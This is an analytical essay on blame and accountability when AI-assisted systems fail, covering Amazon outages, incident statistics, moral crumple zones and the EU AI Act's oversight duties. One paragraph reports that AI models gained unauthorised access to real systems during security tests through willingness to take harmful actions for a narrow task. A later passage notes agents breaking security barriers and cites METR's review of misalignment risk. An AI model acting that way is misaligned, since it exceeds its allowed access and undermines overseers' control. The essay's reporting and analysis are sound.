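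Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error have too wide an effect. But by its own account, better advice from the tool would have prevented the engineer's mistake, as would an up-to-date wiki. Stronger limits on what one engineer could change would have reduced the damage. In Amazon's defence, the engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the wiki directly, though they might also have noticed that the page was old.

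Accounts of the new approval rules conflict. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon said it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. But NDTV cites a Business Insider report, based on internal documents, describing a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that required two reviews before engineers deployed a change. Amazon's statement and the Business Insider report could both be true if the reset applied to every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI.

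Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of protecting its AI tools at its engineers' expense. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, could not recall AWS ever demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of a routine outage. Amazon published two such demands about AI stories within three weeks. This is some evidence for the accusation, but a company may also object more strongly to AI stories because it thinks they are more often wrong. Amazon said the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial claims.

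It is harder for a company to blame an incident on the process alone if it has to say both whether the process failed and whether the model did. Anthropic came closer to doing this after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A misconfigured test environment had given some of the models internet access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed a failure of operational security, but also two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. If it had blamed only the misconfiguration, it would have had less reason to work on the models.

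### Outages with no known link to AI

People can also blame AI without evidence. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's online office services failed worldwide for about a day. On 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the country for more than four hours. The FAA had expanded an AI system for planning air traffic nationwide three days earlier, so AI was easy to suspect.

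Nobody has linked the Microsoft or FAA failure to AI, according to Roda in *When nobody checks the work*. Microsoft initially said that an upgrade had introduced a fault, which a later network change exposed. It said that AI agents were not involved, though it has yet to publish a full report. At the FAA, a contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre when a router began to flood others with traffic. The FAA's backup communications used the same network, so they could not take over. If these accounts are right, a more accurate AI model would not have prevented either failure, but an independent backup might have kept aircraft flying.

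Roda uses the outages to argue that organisations need enough people to review changes, especially as AI tools make changes faster. That is sensible, but the outages don't show how often AI causes such failures. Hall (2026) makes a similar point in *AI code quality* about the AWS outage of October 2025, in which two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the address of a database service. Hall warns that people who blame every outage on a language model will miss the mechanism that caused it. They may then restrict the AI tools and leave the faulty automation running.

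### When limited ability keeps risk low

An absence of serious harm does not prove that a process works, because the model may be unable to do much damage. METR, which evaluates AI models, made this a central point in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review considered Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

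METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions.

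This limits how far the other cases generalise. Since capable agents have already broken through some security barriers, the benefits agency needs to retest its payment cap whenever it changes the model. If a model could defeat every feasible control, changing the process would not prevent the harm, and the remedy would have to be a safer model or no deployment.

### What incident counts leave out

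Counts of AI incidents cannot show how much harm is due to process. *Who's in control of your business?* (Vincze, 2026) cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. This 55% rise does not show that deployments became more dangerous. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per use would have fallen by more than a fifth. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI failures and reported more of them.

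A count also leaves out errors that checks stopped. If the agency's caseworkers catch 140 of 200 wrong letters, only the other 60 can turn into incidents. Every incident has, by definition, got past whatever checks there were, so a list of incidents can make processes look worse than they are. It can do the same to a model that makes very few errors, because it leaves out everything the model got right.

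Even a careful study of all 362 incidents could not divide them neatly into model failures and process failures, because some would be both. Suppose investigators found that a better model would have prevented 250 of them and a better process would have prevented 300. At least 188 would then count as both, and it would be accurate to report either that 83% were process failures or that 69% were model failures.

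It may even be unclear what counts as an AI incident. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in a separate incident monitor, classifies the December interruption as one on the grounds that Kiro malfunctioned, which Amazon disputes. AI generated the entry's text, and the OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views. A more informative study would take a random sample of incidents, have two investigators independently decide whether the process or the model failed and who is answerable, and report how often they disagreed or lacked the facts to decide.

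### Operators who absorb the blame

Finding the causes of a harm does not settle who should answer for it. A caseworker who approves a wrong letter is one cause of the harm it does, and is easy to identify because their name is on the file. The manager who allowed them only a minute per letter may be much harder to identify.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when a complex system fails, a human operator who had little control over it can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, operators made mistakes, but they were working with confusing information from systems that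 other people had designed.

Amazon's phrase "user error" can have the same effect, since it directs attention to the engineer and away from the tool and the people who set its permissions. Operators can still be at fault. If a caseworker had ten minutes and a payslip on the screen but approved the letter unread, it would be reasonable to hold them partly responsible.

Rules that require human oversight can make the problem worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies then legitimise flawed tools by creating a false sense of security. An agency can point out that a caseworker has the final say to defend a tool that it would never allow to decide alone.

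Green would require the agency to show why the tool is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public, or its representatives, would then review the case before the agency adopted the tool. The experiments on automation bias support the demand for evidence, since many reviewers approved wrong answers even under good conditions. But a strict standard could keep out a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it would assist. The agency should therefore have to compare the tool and its overseers with the existing process rather than a perfect one.

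### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides the duty of overseeing a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and to enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has moved to postpone these duties to December 2027 for uses such as public benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

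Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division does not match the causes of the bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and the working environment. The benefits agency's supplier could warn about automation bias on every page, and the caseworkers would still miss errors if the agency gave them too many letters. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act can be read as giving deployers a similar duty, but it does not say so explicitly.

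They also fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. Awareness may not help much, since in the trial, doctors with 20 hours of AI training still reasoned worse after seeing wrong suggestions. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they would judge a provider's measures by whether the bias falls. Correcting too hard for the bias could lead overseers to reject good outputs, and much of the harm would fall on the people affected by those decisions.

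Enforcement would be difficult because a single wrong decision seldom proves automation bias. The caseworker may have misread the rule independently of the system. Sometimes people also disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails a provider's fairness test if the minimum is 80%. The employer might still consider the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law might reach its own view.

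Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the time people spent on each decision. If an agency's caseworkers had approved thousands of letters in two seconds each, a court would not need to know what each one was thinking. Results from tests with planted errors would also help.

These duties may not apply to some systems, because a provider can decide for itself that a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses is not high-risk, for example because it only supports a human assessment. But a person who relies too heavily on the system may let it make the decision in practice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to check the Article 14 safeguards before claiming the exemption.

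EU data protection law treats such decisions more realistically. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this restriction to credit scores from the German company SCHUFA. The court held that a score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it decisively, even when someone at the lender has formal power to decide. An organisation could therefore comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold both providers and deployers responsible. The standards could then change as the evidence improved, without an amendment to the Act.

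### Why a person should still be answerable

There is still reason to hold individuals answerable, even if it seems unfair because overseers miss errors and take the blame for other people's choices. A claimant who has lost a payment needs someone who can explain the decision, reverse it and prevent it from happening again. Software cannot pay compensation, and the threat of a fine or dismissal does not deter it. If an organisation blames its model and names nobody to fix the problem, the claimant has nobody to complain to.

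Vincze, who runs a compliance firm and so has a stake in the matter, proposes that every AI tool should have a named owner with the power to suspend unsafe use. He rejects "system said so" as a defence, and describes a reviewer without the time, training or authority to disagree as "accountability theater". His proposal answers much of Elish's objection if the owner controls the workflow. At the benefits agency, the owner would be the manager who sets how many letters each caseworker reads, not the caseworker. The supplier should answer for known model faults that it failed to disclose or repair.

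A named owner could still become a scapegoat. Suppose the manager asks for more reviewers, the agency's director refuses, and a serious error gets through. The manager should be able to show the request, and the director should have to explain the refusal. Written records of such decisions protect people lower down and make it harder for senior staff to claim they did not know.

People can be answerable for their mistakes without being punished for every one. A caseworker who expects to be fired after reporting a near miss has good reason to keep quiet, and the agency would then lose a warning. It makes sense to require an explanation and a repair in every case, and to punish only people who concealed a danger or ignored one they could have stopped.

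Victims should not have to wait while the organisations involved argue about causes. People wrongly accused by Michigan's system waited nearly nine years for a settlement. The benefits agency could return a claimant's money and pay for the damage as soon as it confirmed the error, then try to recover part of the cost from its supplier.
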